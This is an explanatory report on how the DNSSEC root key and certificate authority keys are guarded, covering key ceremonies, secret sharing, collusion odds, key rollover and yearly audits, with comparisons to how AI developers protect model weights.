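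The auditor could not witness the training either. An HSM generates a key inside one sealed device while a few people watch. Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of processors, which hold the weights in memory and change them at every step. The software regularly saves full copies so that a crash does not waste the run, and engineers may inspect those copies or restart from them. The weights are not created at a single moment, and further training produces new versions. Someone in the data centre would see racks of machines and a screen of charts. An auditor could still examine where the saved copies went and which accounts could read them, but this would require testing controls over a long period, more like a yearly audit than a key ceremony.

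## Splitting control of a key among several people

An auditor who attends a key generation can confirm that no copies of the key existed outside the HSM at the start. Afterwards, the operator has to keep the key usable without letting anyone use it alone. CAs promise this in a line or two of their practice statements. The operators of the DNSSEC root publish much more, including the thresholds, the duties and number of people in each role, and what staff will do if the key holders cannot attend.

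### Rooms, safes and boxes

Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, operates the root's KSK from two sites, one in El Segundo, California, and the other on the east coast of the United States. Each site has a spare HSM. If both devices at one site fail, staff can use the duplicates at the other, as a speaker explained at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021).

The root's counterpart of a CPS is ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025). IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) dates from before the operators changed their HSMs, but it describes the rooms and roles in more detail. Anyone trying to use the key meets these barriers in order:

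1. The outer areas of the building, which some trained staff may enter alone.
2. The ceremony room, where at least two authorised people must be present at all times.
3. The safe room, a cage that opens only from the ceremony room. Entry takes a Ceremony Administrator, who runs the event, together with an Internal Witness, who attests that staff followed the procedure.
4. Two safes, one for the HSMs and one for the credentials that activate them. Two Safe Security Controllers know the combination of each safe, and nobody may know both combinations.
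5. Seven deposit boxes inside the credentials safe, one for each Crypto Officer. A box opens only with the officer's own key and a guard key that the administrator holds.
6. The officer's credential, for example a smartcard, in a tamper-evident bag with its own number. The HSM needs three of the seven credentials before it will sign.

A controller who knows a combination cannot enter the safe room without an escort, and the administrator and witness who can enter do not know the combination. According to ICANN, getting past all the barriers takes at least seven people: an administrator, a witness, two controllers and three officers. The 2022 procedure requires at least nine people for a routine signing, because it adds another witness and a System Administrator, who deals with equipment failures.

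ICANN lets each person hold only one trusted role. No controller or officer may serve both sites. People who help control the KSK may not help control the root's operational keys, which the American company Verisign holds, and auditors may not help control any of these keys.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publicly sets the PIN on every smartcard to 11223344. The protection therefore comes from having the card, and a forgotten PIN can't lock the operators out.

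### The Trusted Community Representatives

The Crypto Officers are among 21 Trusted Community Representatives, whom ICANN chooses from the internet's technical community. None may have ties to ICANN, PTI or Verisign. Fourteen are Crypto Officers, seven for each site. The other seven are Recovery Key Share Holders, who serve both sites and would help rebuild the key after a disaster. ICANN stated in the original invitation, IANA's *Launch TCR Selection*, that it aimed to "improve confidence and acceptance" of DNSSEC among the wider internet community.

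Under the 2022 procedure, no contract obliges the representatives to carry out their duties, so ICANN cannot order an officer to produce a key, but it also cannot require officers to attend.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the representatives' names, countries and years of service, even though the list could help someone find a person to bribe. According to IANA's *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives*, the representatives are also supposed to tell other engineers how well ICANN's staff look after the key, which they could hardly do anonymously.

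### Secret sharing

The Recovery Key Share Holders hold shares of a secret number. Secret sharing splits a secret among several people so that any group of a set size can recover it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. It works because three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through two points. To let any three people recover a secret number, a computer picks a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that height and gives each person a different point elsewhere on the curve.

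Suppose the secret is 11. The computer picks two random numbers, here 5 and 3, and forms 11 + 5x + 3x². It works modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Setting x to 1 gives 19, which leaves 2, so holder 1 gets the share 2. The same sum for the other holders gives:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 2 | 16 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 6 |

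Holders 1 and 3 have the same value, which does no harm because a share also includes the holder's number.

When holders 1, 2 and 4 meet, they multiply their shares by 14, 15 and 6 and add the results. That gives 28 + 240 + 66 = 334, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. The multipliers depend only on which holders are present, so anyone can work them out in advance.

Without holder 4, the other two can compute 28 + 240 = 268, which is 13 modulo 17. They then know that the secret is 13 plus six times holder 4's share, modulo 17. But that share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret. A share of 11 would make the secret 11, and a share of 12 would make it 0. The two holders therefore cannot rule out any value, however much computing power they have. Real systems use numbers much larger than 17, so guessing is impractical too.

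### Credentials and shares

ICANN gives each officer part of the activation data that the HSM needs to sign, while the signing key stays in the device. Three officers who took their credentials elsewhere could not sign anything without the HSM. By contrast, people who combine enough shares of a signing key can rebuild it on any computer.

With credentials, the threshold holds only if the HSM works as its maker claims and staff have configured it properly. Splitting the key into shares guarantees the threshold mathematically, but this protects the key only if the machine that created the shares kept no copy of the key.

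ICANN keeps the DNS root's key-signing key (KSK) whole and splits a second key, which encrypts the KSK's backups. Five Recovery Key Share Holders can rebuild the second key, but they would still need an encrypted backup. That is kept in a safe, and reaching it requires an administrator, a witness and a controller. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an option the US government considered in 2008, would instead have given each of several separate organisations a "fragment or share of the KSK".

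### The current thresholds

Using the KSK takes three of a site's seven Crypto Officers, and the three must stay for as long as the HSM is active. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups takes five of the seven Recovery Key Share Holders. Both thresholds survived the recent change of hardware, in which the operators added Thales Luna HSMs for KSK-2024 alongside their older Keyper devices. IANA sets out the rules for both:

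| | Keyper HSMs (older) | Thales Luna HSMs (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Officers needed to activate | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Shares needed for recovery | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Key that the shares rebuild | Storage master key | Domain key |
| Backups for each site | Two smartcards | Two backup HSMs |
| Minimum certification | FIPS 140-2, level 4 | FIPS 140-3, level 3 |

The new devices need to meet only level 3, the second-highest level of their standard, while the old ones had to meet the highest. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) says the benefit of accepting level 3 is wider vendor support.

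For the domain key, ICANN's practice statement refers to five of seven "Recovery Key Share Holders or Crypto Officers". This wording does not make clear whether the officers also hold a set of recovery shares.

ICANN does not explain why it requires three officers but five recovery holders. The reason may be where the credentials and shares are kept. The officers' credentials stay in a safe at the site, watched by cameras and other people. The recovery holders keep their shares in bank boxes or similar places of their own choosing, where ICANN can't watch them, so requiring more holders makes sense.

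### How likely is collusion?

Suppose each of the seven officers at a site is dishonest with probability 5%, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* are dishonest is the number of ways to choose *k* people from seven, multiplied by 0.05<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.95<sup>7 − *k*</sup>. This comes to 69.8% for none, 25.7% for one and 4.1% for two, which leaves about a 0.38% chance, or 1 in 266, that at least three are dishonest.

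Three dishonest officers would still need help from staff. If two people hold a role, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The 2022 procedure requires at least two administrators, two witnesses and two controllers for each of a site's two safes. A plot needs one person from each of these four pairs, so multiplying the 0.38% chance of three dishonest officers by 9.75% four times gives about 0.34 in a million. With two sites, the chance that at least one has a full set of plotters is about twice that.

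This fits ICANN's published estimate for the root, which puts the probability of finding a colluding group at less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. ICANN does not show its calculation or justify the 5%. At 10%, the same calculation for one site gives about 33 in a million, roughly a hundred times the result at 5%.

Adding people to a role makes absences easier to cover but collusion more likely. The 2022 procedure prefers four administrators and four witnesses in total. If all of them could enter the same site, the chance of a full set of plotters there would rise to about 1.2 in a million, because a plotter would have more people to approach.

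The assumption of independence is probably the weakest part of the estimate. The administrators, witnesses and controllers work for ICANN or PTI, so the same managers can instruct them all. If there is a 1% chance that something, perhaps an order from the top or a threat, brings over all four staff roles at once, the chance of a full set of plotters is at least 1% of the 0.38% chance of recruiting enough outside officers. That is 38 in a million, more than a hundred times the figure for independent people. The outside officers then provide nearly all the remaining protection.

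A court could also compel many of these people at once. Both sites are in the United States, and California law governs the practice statement. ICANN reserves the right to disclose confidential information if it believes in good faith that a subpoena or similar process makes this necessary, and its list of confidential information includes private keys and whatever is needed to recover them. That clause may well be boilerplate, since ICANN based the document on an older Verisign one, and the HSM will not release an unencrypted key anyway. But staff who signed something because a judge told them to would not think of themselves as dishonest, so a 5% dishonesty rate does not cover that case. Officers abroad are harder for an American court to reach, but it would need only three of the seven to comply.

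Staff can also get the credentials without the officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers what happens when too few officers can attend and the root's signatures are about to expire. If there is time, officers may send their deposit box keys in advance, for example in tamper-evident packaging. Otherwise staff drill the boxes open and film the event.

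An administrator, a witness and two controllers could reach the boxes and drill them open even without an emergency, and the published PIN would not stop them. On the assumptions above, the chance that a site has a dishonest person in each of those four roles is about 1 in 11,000. The officers' keys therefore protect mainly against secret use, because an officer would find a drilled lock or a broken seal at the next ceremony. The cameras and entry logs might reveal the plot sooner. IANA seems to have this in mind when it calls "undetected" theft or unauthorised use of the key "completely unacceptable".

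### Absence, lost shares and lockout

A higher threshold makes collusion less likely but makes it harder to gather enough people. The table below shows both effects for a group of seven, if each member has a 5% chance of being dishonest and a 10% chance of being unable to attend.

| People needed out of 7 | Chance that enough are dishonest | Chance that too few can come |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 23 | 1 in 156,000 |
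| 3 | 1 in 266 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 4 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 370 |
| 5 | 1 in 166,000 | 1 in 39 |
| 6 | 1 in 9.6 million | 1 in 7 |

With a threshold of five, staff who need a key four times a year would be unable to use it about once a decade. A threshold that high would be a poor choice for routine signing but is easier to accept for a recovery that may never happen.

IANA invites more than three of the seven officers to each ceremony, but not all of them, to allow for problems such as delayed flights. It normally alternates between the two sets of officers, so each officer travels once or twice a year on average, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. If each officer has a 10% chance of missing the event, inviting three would produce a quorum 73% of the time, inviting four 95%, and inviting five 99%. Four officers took part in the April 2025 ceremony, and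 one of them described it in an article published by LACNIC (2025), the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. IANA also kept the day after its February 2026 ceremony free as a backup date, according to its *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026).

A single event, such as a travel ban, could keep every officer away at once. In April 2020 ICANN added a section to its practice statement allowing documented departures from normal controls in a disaster. It also wrote rules for producing signatures further in advance than usual.

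The recovery shares could go missing without anyone noticing for years, so IANA requires each holder to prove once a year that they still have theirs. Any five of the seven shares are enough for recovery, so two can be lost. If more are lost, the operators can create a new recovery key and new shares, as long as an HSM still holds the KSK. The 2022 procedure requires all seven holders to attend when the operators do this.

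The KSK would be lost if every HSM failed and the operators could not restore a backup. The root's existing signatures would remain valid for at least 33 more days. ICANN has committed to publishing an interim key within 48 hours and giving resolver operators at least 30 days to install it. Resolvers that missed the change could cause disruption across the internet, but the operators could recover from it.

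### Multi-person approval at AI developers

Anthropic's two-party rule for access to weights and OpenAI's multi-party approval for access to weight storage are the AI developers' nearest equivalents to these thresholds. Neither company stated how many people can act as one of the parties, and a larger group is more likely to include at least two dishonest people. At a 5% rate of dishonesty, the chance of this is 4% for a group of 7, 26% for a group of 20 and 72% for a group of 50. A 5% rate is probably much too high for vetted staff, but even at 0.5%, the chance for a group of 50 is 2.6%.

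These figures are too high as estimates of actual theft, because two dishonest people also have to find each other. But a thief may not need a dishonest partner if a careless one will approve the request. A Crypto Officer travels to a ceremony that typically takes three or four hours and watches the others throughout, whereas a colleague who receives the tenth access request of the day might approve it after reading only the title.

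The developers' approvals probably resemble the officers' credentials more than shares, with software checking that two people have agreed. If so, an administrator of that software may be able to bypass the rule, much as staff at the root can drill a deposit box. The administrator might leave no trace unless somebody else keeps the logs. A developer could use secret sharing for the backup of a wrapping key, which would seldom be needed, but it would be awkward for weights in daily service, because machines have to load them at any hour without waiting for several people to meet. The developer would also have to guard against lockout. The root's operators can replace a lost KSK, but a developer that lost the only wrapping key for its only copy of a model would have to train the model again.

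Neither company mentioned approvers from outside. If both parties work for the developer, the same executives can instruct them both. The rule then helps protect the company from a rogue employee, but not outsiders from a decision by the company, such as sending a copy of the weights somewhere it has promised not to. ICANN dealt with the equivalent problem by giving keys to people it does not employ. A developer could do the same for rare operations, such as copying weights to a new data centre or restoring a wrapping key from backup, without slowing everyday work.

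## Using the DNSSEC root key in public

Outside officers help ICANN use the DNSSEC root key at public ceremonies. IANA streams each ceremony live, admits a few members of the public and the press, and posts the recordings and paperwork afterwards. In slides, IANA (2020) explained that DNSSEC provides security only if the community is confident that nobody has compromised the root key.

Ceremony 60, for example, took place in El Segundo, California, on 11 February 2026. Staff had to sign the root's operational keys for April to June and bring a new backup HSM into service.

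### Before the day

According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling*, staff try to set each ceremony's date at least six months ahead. Foley (2025), IANA's cryptographic key manager, announced Ceremony 60 on 22 August 2025, missing that goal by eleven days. IANA also posts an agenda and a draft script. In *Root KSK Ceremony 59*, IANA advises observers to read the draft first, and those who do can tell when staff depart from it.

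The data to be signed is also prepared in advance. Duane Wessels of Verisign, the company that holds the root's operational keys, describes the process in *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023). A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign writes a file called the Key Signing Request, which contains the public halves of the keys for the coming quarter. Verisign divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days and requests a signature for each. In Wessels's example from 2022, each signature was valid for 21 days and a new one began every ten days, so a late update would not have left the root without a valid signature.

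An attacker could try to forge the root zone by adding their own key to this request. If the KSK signed that key, the attacker could sign false directory entries that resolvers would accept until the KSK's signature expired. The most public step of the ceremony guards against this.

### In the ceremony room

The details vary, but a routine signing goes roughly as follows:

1. Two controllers open the safes. A second administrator and witness stay in the ceremony room while the first pair are in the safe room, so nobody is alone in either.
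2. Staff take out an HSM, a laptop, a DVD and the officers' smartcards, and check the numbered tamper-evident bags. In ICANN's *ABC DNSSEC Key Ceremony Scripts* (2012), a demonstration script, staff read a bag's number aloud and match it to the one on record from the last sealing. A different number would mean that somebody had replaced the bag.
3. Staff compute the hash of the DVD and compare it with the published one. The laptop starts from this disc, which nobody can write to.
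4. Three officers' cards activate the HSM. One cable carries data between it and the laptop, and another carries its own messages to a log.
5. The signing program reads the request from a USB stick, checks it, and displays the dates, the numbers that identify the keys and the digest of the file.
6. A Verisign representative proves their identity and employment, then reads out the digest of the file that Verisign sent. The others compare it with the screen.
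7. The administrator tells the program to sign. Staff copy the result to a USB stick, and IANA usually sends it to Verisign the next day.
8. Staff seal the equipment in new bags, record the numbers for next time and lock everything away.

The representative reads the digest aloud as words, because people easily mishear a string of 64 characters. The program converts each pair of characters into a word from the PGP Word List. The 32 words in Wessels's example began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". Words of two and three syllables alternate, so a listener would notice if the reader skipped one. If somebody had altered the request after it left Verisign, nearly every word would be different. This step can't catch a bad key that Verisign itself put in the request, because the representative would read out a matching digest.

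The signing takes up little of the day. In the IANA record of Ceremony 60, the HSM's log starts at 11:10 local time, 70 minutes after the ceremony was due to begin. The signing program ran three times, at 12:06, 12:14 and 12:18. Staff spent most of the morning getting to the key and checking what they were about to sign.

### What a stranger can check at home

IANA posted about 11 gigabytes of video from the ceremony, along with scripts, software and logs. It also posted a separate script and footage for the tests of new equipment. A reader can test some of this material but has to take some of it on trust:

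| Published item | What a reader can do at home | What the reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Draft and annotated scripts | Compare them with each other and with the video | That the notes cover anything out of shot |
| Laptop's operating system and its hash | Recompute the hash and look for the same one on the video | That the disc on camera is the one staff used |
| Signing logs | Compare the dates and key numbers with the signatures in the root zone | That the program did not run at other times |
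| HSM log | Follow the order of events | That the log is complete |
| Footage from three cameras | Watch every step that the cameras caught | What happened inside the HSM |

A matching hash shows only that two files are the same, not that the software is harmless. IANA also posts the code, so programmers can check it for hidden functions.

The best check is to look up the KSK's current signatures in the root zone and test them with the public key, which anyone can do without IANA's files. RSA also allows exactly one valid signature for each input (in the toy example with the number 33, only 16 matches the digest 4), so a tampered HSM could not leak parts of the key by choosing among several valid signatures.

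Outsiders cannot verify that the KSK signed nothing else, because an attacker with a signature over a rogue key would show it only to the chosen victims and not publish it in the root zone. The evidence against such a signature is the logs, the cameras, and the seals that protect the equipment between ceremonies. ICANN's own staff keep most of these records, though the officers and the auditor can look at the seals themselves.

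Readers also have to trust IANA about the destruction of old equipment. Staff retired two HSMs at each site in 2026. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* includes certificates of destruction for the critical components of the two Virginia HSMs, in files dated the day after the ceremony. Readers cannot confirm for themselves which components were destroyed.

### Departures from the script

IANA calls a departure from the script an exception. The cause may be an error in the script, a missed step, an absent participant or faulty equipment. Staff consult the people in the room, agree on a plan, carry it out and document it for the auditors. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, the internal witness's job is to make sure the administrator follows the script and to record any deviations.

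Exceptions seem to be common. A Crypto Officer who took part in the April 2025 ceremony wrote for LACNIC that it was the first without any since they had become an officer two years earlier, though they would not have attended every ceremony in that time. The recorded exceptions are a reason to believe the records, because people who follow a script for hours will occasionally make mistakes. A long run of perfect records would suggest that the witness was not writing them down.

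The internal witness works for the same organisation as the administrator, so outsiders need some way to catch an exception that the witness does not record. The officers and the auditor can object during the ceremony, and anybody can later compare the video with the annotated script, though probably few people do.

The biggest recent disruptions came in 2020. In February, a problem with a safe made IANA postpone Ceremony 40, which it lists as taking place on Sunday 16 February. The delay did no harm because the root did not need the new signatures until 1 April. In April 2026, staff serviced both safes at the Virginia site as separate ceremonies, each with its own script and footage.

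By April 2020 IANA faced a harder problem, because the officers could not travel. When someone on a public mailing list asked about travel bans, Davies (2020) replied for IANA, in *ceremonies in April, and managing things less critical and the KSK*, that the next ceremony would not take its normal form. The day before the ceremony, The Register (2020) reported that IANA had obtained a special waiver to enter its own facility. Staff would work there in protective clothing, while people thousands of miles away watched on YouTube and commented in the chat.

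The live video, the chat through which officers could object, and the outside audit took the place of the officers' presence. Staff could use the HSM without the officers there because it requires their cards, which were already in the safe. To make the key's next use less urgent, staff signed for three quarters at once. They did so again in February 2021, so two ceremonies replaced six. Verisign therefore had to supply some of its operational keys more than eight months before their first use. In-person ceremonies resumed in 2022, according to Wessels and Arends.

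Sergey Myasoedov objected to the substitute on another mailing list. He argued that the community representatives were the only source of confidence in the KSK, and that using the key without them was bad for trust. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that he hoped confidence did not rest on them alone, because anyone could watch the process and an independent firm audited it.

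Both had a point. A remote officer can follow the script and raise an objection in the chat, but cannot inspect a seal up close or withhold a card if staff ignore the objection. The arrangement was good enough for a few emergency ceremonies, but making it permanent would have left the officers able to do little more than watch.

### Changing the key, 2024 to 2027

To replace the KSK, ICANN has to get a new public key into resolvers worldwide that it does not control. According to IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024), IANA published a digest of KSK-2024's public half for software makers in July 2024 and planned to add the key itself in October. The key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, signed with the old KSK.

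Resolvers that update themselves trust a new key only after seeing it, validly signed, for 30 days. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that an attacker trying to introduce a false key would therefore have to keep control for more than a month. ICANN waited much longer than 30 days, partly to give software makers time and partly to have a replacement ready if it had to retire the old key quickly.

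Some resolvers report which keys they trust. About 90% of them had accepted KSK-2024 after the first month, and more than 95% after about 500 days. ICANN had postponed the previous key change from 2017 to 2018 because of similar reports. Those earlier reports were hard to interpret because some resolvers listed trusted keys that the root had never used.

Staff prepared the switch itself at Ceremony 62, on 12 August 2026. IANA gives each stage of the change a letter. In stage D both keys are in the root zone and the old one signs, and in stage E the new one signs. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* lists four signing runs:

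- one to move from D to E;
- one to go back from E to D if the switch went badly;
- one to remain in D if ICANN postponed it;
- one for C, apparently a fallback stage without the new key.

ICANN could therefore have reversed the change without calling another ceremony.

KSK-2024 took over on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that it had completed the switch on schedule, had heard of some affected systems and was still assessing them. JPRS did not say how many systems were affected. A widespread failure would have been obvious, because resolvers that check signatures stop working without the new key.

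Anyone could confirm the change without relying on ICANN's statement. Each signature includes a number identifying the key that made it, and the number in the signature on the root's key set changed from 20326 to 38696.

A month later, on 12 November, staff in Culpeper, Virginia, held Ceremony 63 and signed for the first quarter of 2027, which includes 11 January, when ICANN plans to revoke the old key. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* again lists four runs, which started within about 14 minutes of each other. The main run moves the root from stage E to stage F, in which the old key is marked as revoked. Another would keep the root in E if ICANN delayed the revocation.

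DNSSEC requires the old key to sign its own revocation, since otherwise anyone could revoke someone else's key. A resolver that has accepted the revocation will not trust the key again. This is probably why the fallback from stage F leads to stage G instead of back to E.

A revoked private key still exists until it is deleted. IANA has scheduled the old KSK to be deleted on 29 April 2027, and will generate KSK-2027, which is due to replace the old key's successor, the next day. Deletion matters because some resolvers keep revoked keys. About 3.5% of those that report their keys still hold the KSK from 2010, which ICANN revoked in 2019, and a surviving copy of that private key might be used to deceive them. Outsiders can see a revocation in the root zone, but they have to rely on witnesses and cameras to confirm a deletion.

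### The outside audit

An independent accounting firm audits the KSK system every year, according to IANA's *Audit Programs*, and a representative attends the ceremonies. The audit produces a SOC 3 report, a public report on a service provider's controls. ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report* for the year to November 2023 covers security, availability and processing integrity (broadly, whether the system does its work completely and correctly). IANA (2026) announced that the audit for the year to November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without exceptions.

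This is consistent with the officer's account of frequent exceptions, because a ceremony exception is a departure from the script, while an audit exception is a failure of a control. When an operator skips a line, the control has still worked if the witness records the omission and the group agrees on a remedy.

A separate audit, which Grant Thornton carried out for Verisign, covers the company's operational keys for calendar year 2025. Someone who wants assurance about the whole signing process needs both reports.

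### Few uses and public inputs

ICANN can use the KSK in public because it uses the key so rarely. A routine ceremony lasts about three hours, so one person could watch a year's use of the key in about two working days. The program's input is also safe to show because it consists of public keys and dates, and the output goes into a public directory. Staff need to hide only the private key, which stays inside the HSM, and the secrets on the cards.

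Verisign signs with the root's operational keys without an audience, whenever the contents of the root zone change. Outsiders rely instead on the yearly audit and on each key being used for only three months before Verisign replaces it.

Model weights in daily service are more like these operational keys than like the KSK. A developer's machines use the weights at all hours, so witnesses could not attend each use. The inputs are customers' questions and documents, which the developer can't put on a live stream. Replacing the weights every quarter would not make a stolen copy worthless, because the old model would still run.

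## Auditing custody every year

A CA's intermediate keys sign customers' certificates around the clock, without observers like those at the DNSSEC root's ceremonies. Outsiders rely instead on an auditor, who examines the CA's controls once a year and issues an opinion that the CA must publish.

### Two schemes

The CA/Browser Forum accepts two main kinds of audit. Accountants carry out WebTrust audits against criteria that the American and Canadian accountants' institutes first developed together. Chartered Professional Accountants of Canada (CPA Canada) now runs the programme and enrols the firms that may take part, according to its *Overview of WebTrust services*. Many European CAs instead follow standards from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, and hire a certification body such as TÜV NORD to audit them.

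The original WebTrust criteria date from July 2000. The oldest edition that the Forum still accepts is version 2.2, CPA Canada's *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2019). CPA Canada's *Principles and criteria and practitioner guidance* lists version 2.2.2. A CA that issues certificates for websites must also meet criteria based on the Baseline Requirements and on network security. CPA Canada (2023) announced separate criteria for network security.

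| | WebTrust | ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Accounting firm enrolled by CPA Canada | Certification body accredited under the ISO 17065 standard |
| Main criteria | Version 2.2 or newer | EN 319 411-1, version 1.4.1 or newer |
| Result | Opinion on a statement by the CA's management | Attestation that the CA conforms to the standard |
| How problems appear | Qualifications to the opinion | Non-conformities |

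European auditors cannot always use the newest standard. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026), Matthias Wiedenhorst of TÜV NORD said that auditors must be accredited again for each new version, and that European Union law prescribes particular versions for some audits.

Either kind of auditor must be independent of the CA, employ people who understand certificate systems, be bound by a law or professional code, and carry at least a million dollars of liability insurance. The Baseline Requirements state the independence rule in a single line. The Forum left the section on the auditor's relationship to the audited organisation blank, so details such as whether an auditor may also sell the CA other services depend on the professional codes.

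A government CA can use an internal government audit if its own policy requires one. That audit must cover everything in WebTrust or ETSI, or use comparable criteria that the public can read.

### What a year's audit covers

As in Let's Encrypt's ceremony report, the CA's management signs an assertion and the auditor tests whether it is fair. Management is therefore responsible for the facts and the auditor for the opinion, so executives cannot easily claim later that custody was the auditor's job.

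A point-in-time audit, the kind used for key ceremonies, can show that the cage had two locks on 1 March, but not that anyone used both in April. A period-of-time audit tests whether the controls worked throughout the period covered, so CAs need one every year once they are issuing certificates.

The Forum requires audit periods to follow each other without a break and to last no longer than a year. Even a gap of a few weeks would matter, because someone with brief access could copy a key and use it years later. The CA then has three months after each period to publish the report. If an engineer broke a rule on the first day of a year-long period, the public might wait 15 months for the report covering that day. A CA that misses the three-month deadline must add an explanation signed by its auditor.

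The Forum's unbroken sequence of audit periods covers the time when a CA issues certificates, but a key can be stolen before its first certificate or after its last. The WebTrust criteria cover more of the end of a key's life. Their 2017 edition extended the rule on destroying keys to copies made for any purpose, and added criteria for transporting keys and moving them between systems. Entrust's transfer of keys to Sectigo involved such moves.

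### How an auditor tests custody

The criteria are broad. India's regulator for CAs, the Controller of Certifying Authorities, uses very similar headings, and the Controller of Certifying Authorities' *Adequacy of Security policies and implementation* asks for "reasonable assurance that CA private keys remain confidential and maintain their integrity". An auditor cannot test that sentence directly, so they test the particular controls that the CA has chosen to meet it. They ask staff questions, watch them work, inspect records and sometimes repeat a procedure themselves. Firms differ in the details, but the tests for three criteria would typically go like this:

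- **Storage and backup.** The auditor gets the CA's inventory of HSMs and backup devices, visits each site and compares serial numbers and seals with the inventory. They watch staff open the safe, to see whether one person could do it. They also trace each copy in the ceremony records to a device they have seen.
- **Access.** The auditor lists everyone with a badge, safe combination or login that leads to a key, and compares them with the people appointed to trusted roles. Someone who left the company in June should not have a working badge in July. The auditor then picks entries from the door log and asks for proof that two authorised people were present.
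- **Destruction.** The auditor compares the key inventories from the start and end of the year. For each key that has gone, they read the signed destruction record and check that it accounts for every copy, unless they attended the destruction, as Deloitte did at Entrust.

Auditors usually test access by checking a sample of records. Suppose a key room's door log has 400 entries for the year, and staff broke the two-person rule in four of them. An auditor who checks 25 entries at random has a 23% chance of picking at least one of the four. If staff broke the rule 40 times, the chance rises to 93%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of four violations, the auditor would need to check 211 entries, more than half the log. Sampling is therefore much less reliable at finding single violations than repeated ones, even though a thief needs only one visit to the room.

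A sample also can't include an entry that somebody deleted from the log. An auditor can check whether the log is complete by comparing it with a record that other people control, such as camera footage or the HSM's own list of logins, but this takes longer.

Every quarter, the CA must also check a random sample of at least 3% of the certificates it has issued since the last check. A 3% sample has about a 3% chance of including any one rogue certificate.

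Readers of an audit report usually cannot tell how large the auditor's samples were. The root programs behind the Common CA Database tried to change this by requiring audit statements to disclose sampling methods, starting in January 2027. At the CA/Browser Forum's March 2026 meeting, Tim Crawford of BDO objected that CAs' records vary too much and that auditors could not confirm that a given set of records was complete. He added that audits of American companies' financial controls contain no statistical samples either. A representative of Amazon's CA was concerned that some of the information was commercially sensitive. According to the minutes, the database's steering committee agreed to drop the requirement until it could be better defined.

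Crawford's objection is reasonable, since a misleading number might be worse than none. But a Microsoft representative said the root programs had wanted the information to understand how audits work. If the root programs do not know how auditors choose samples, other readers are unlikely to know.

### Reading an opinion letter

CertiPath (2025), a company that links other organisations' certificate systems, published one of the more recent WebTrust letters. It uses version 2.2.2 of the criteria and covers 1 September 2024 to 31 August 2025, so a reader concerned about an event in October 2025 has to wait for the next letter.

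The audit covers sections 1 to 9 of CertiPath's rules (the whole RFC 3647 outline) and its agreements with other organisations. This matters because the criteria measure a CA partly against its own promises, so a CA that promises little can pass on those points by doing little.

The main statement about custody in CertiPath's letter is that "logical and physical access to CA systems and data is restricted to authorized individuals". A company might publish almost the same sentence about model weights, and neither version would give the number of people with access. The statement in the letter is more useful because it applies to stated dates, the governing documents can be consulted to see who is authorised, and an outside firm has signed an opinion on it.

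A reader should next check which keys the report covers. For CAs that browsers trust, the Forum requires the report to include the SHA-256 fingerprint of every root and intermediate certificate in scope. Deloitte's *2024 AffirmTrust WebTrust for CA Report* (2024), on a brand owned by Entrust, lists the CAs in an attachment, with the roots first. If a certificate's fingerprint is missing from the relevant report, the auditor's opinion does not cover that key.

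In an unqualified opinion, the auditor finds management's assertion fair. In a qualified opinion, the auditor names exceptions, meaning controls that did not meet the criteria, and finds the rest of the assertion fair. The WebTrust seal that a CA may display on its website does not show which opinion the CA received, because CPA Canada (2024) allows seals for both. Deloitte describes AffirmTrust's seal as only a "symbolic representation" of the report's contents, with no added assurance.

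The CA's controls need only give it "reasonable assurance" that it meets the criteria, and the auditor needs only reasonable assurance that the controls did so. Neither level of assurance is expressed as a percentage. The auditor's opinion also covers only "all material respects", so the auditor may judge a lapse too small to affect it.

The model text in the CA/Browser Forum's *Report on Description of its Certification Authority System* lists other limits. People make mistakes and can get around controls, and a control that worked last year may stop working when conditions change. These warnings are standard, but they are important for custody because two employees could get around a control by colluding to copy a key, and even a competent auditor may miss it.

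### Who pays, and who checks the auditor

The CA chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client to a more lenient firm. Ordinary web users, who depend on the auditor's opinion, are not customers of either party. Audits of company accounts have the same problem, and the usual answer is that a firm's reputation is worth more than one client. This is probably true of large firms, but less clearly true of a small firm that depends on a few CAs.

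Auditors also help set their own standards. *WebTrust for CA Update* (Crawford and Dubko, 2025) lists both writers as co-chairs of the task force responsible for the criteria. Dubko works for CPA Canada and Crawford for BDO, which audits Let's Encrypt. Few people outside auditing know enough to write workable criteria, but the arrangement put an auditor in a strong position to oppose disclosing sampling methods.

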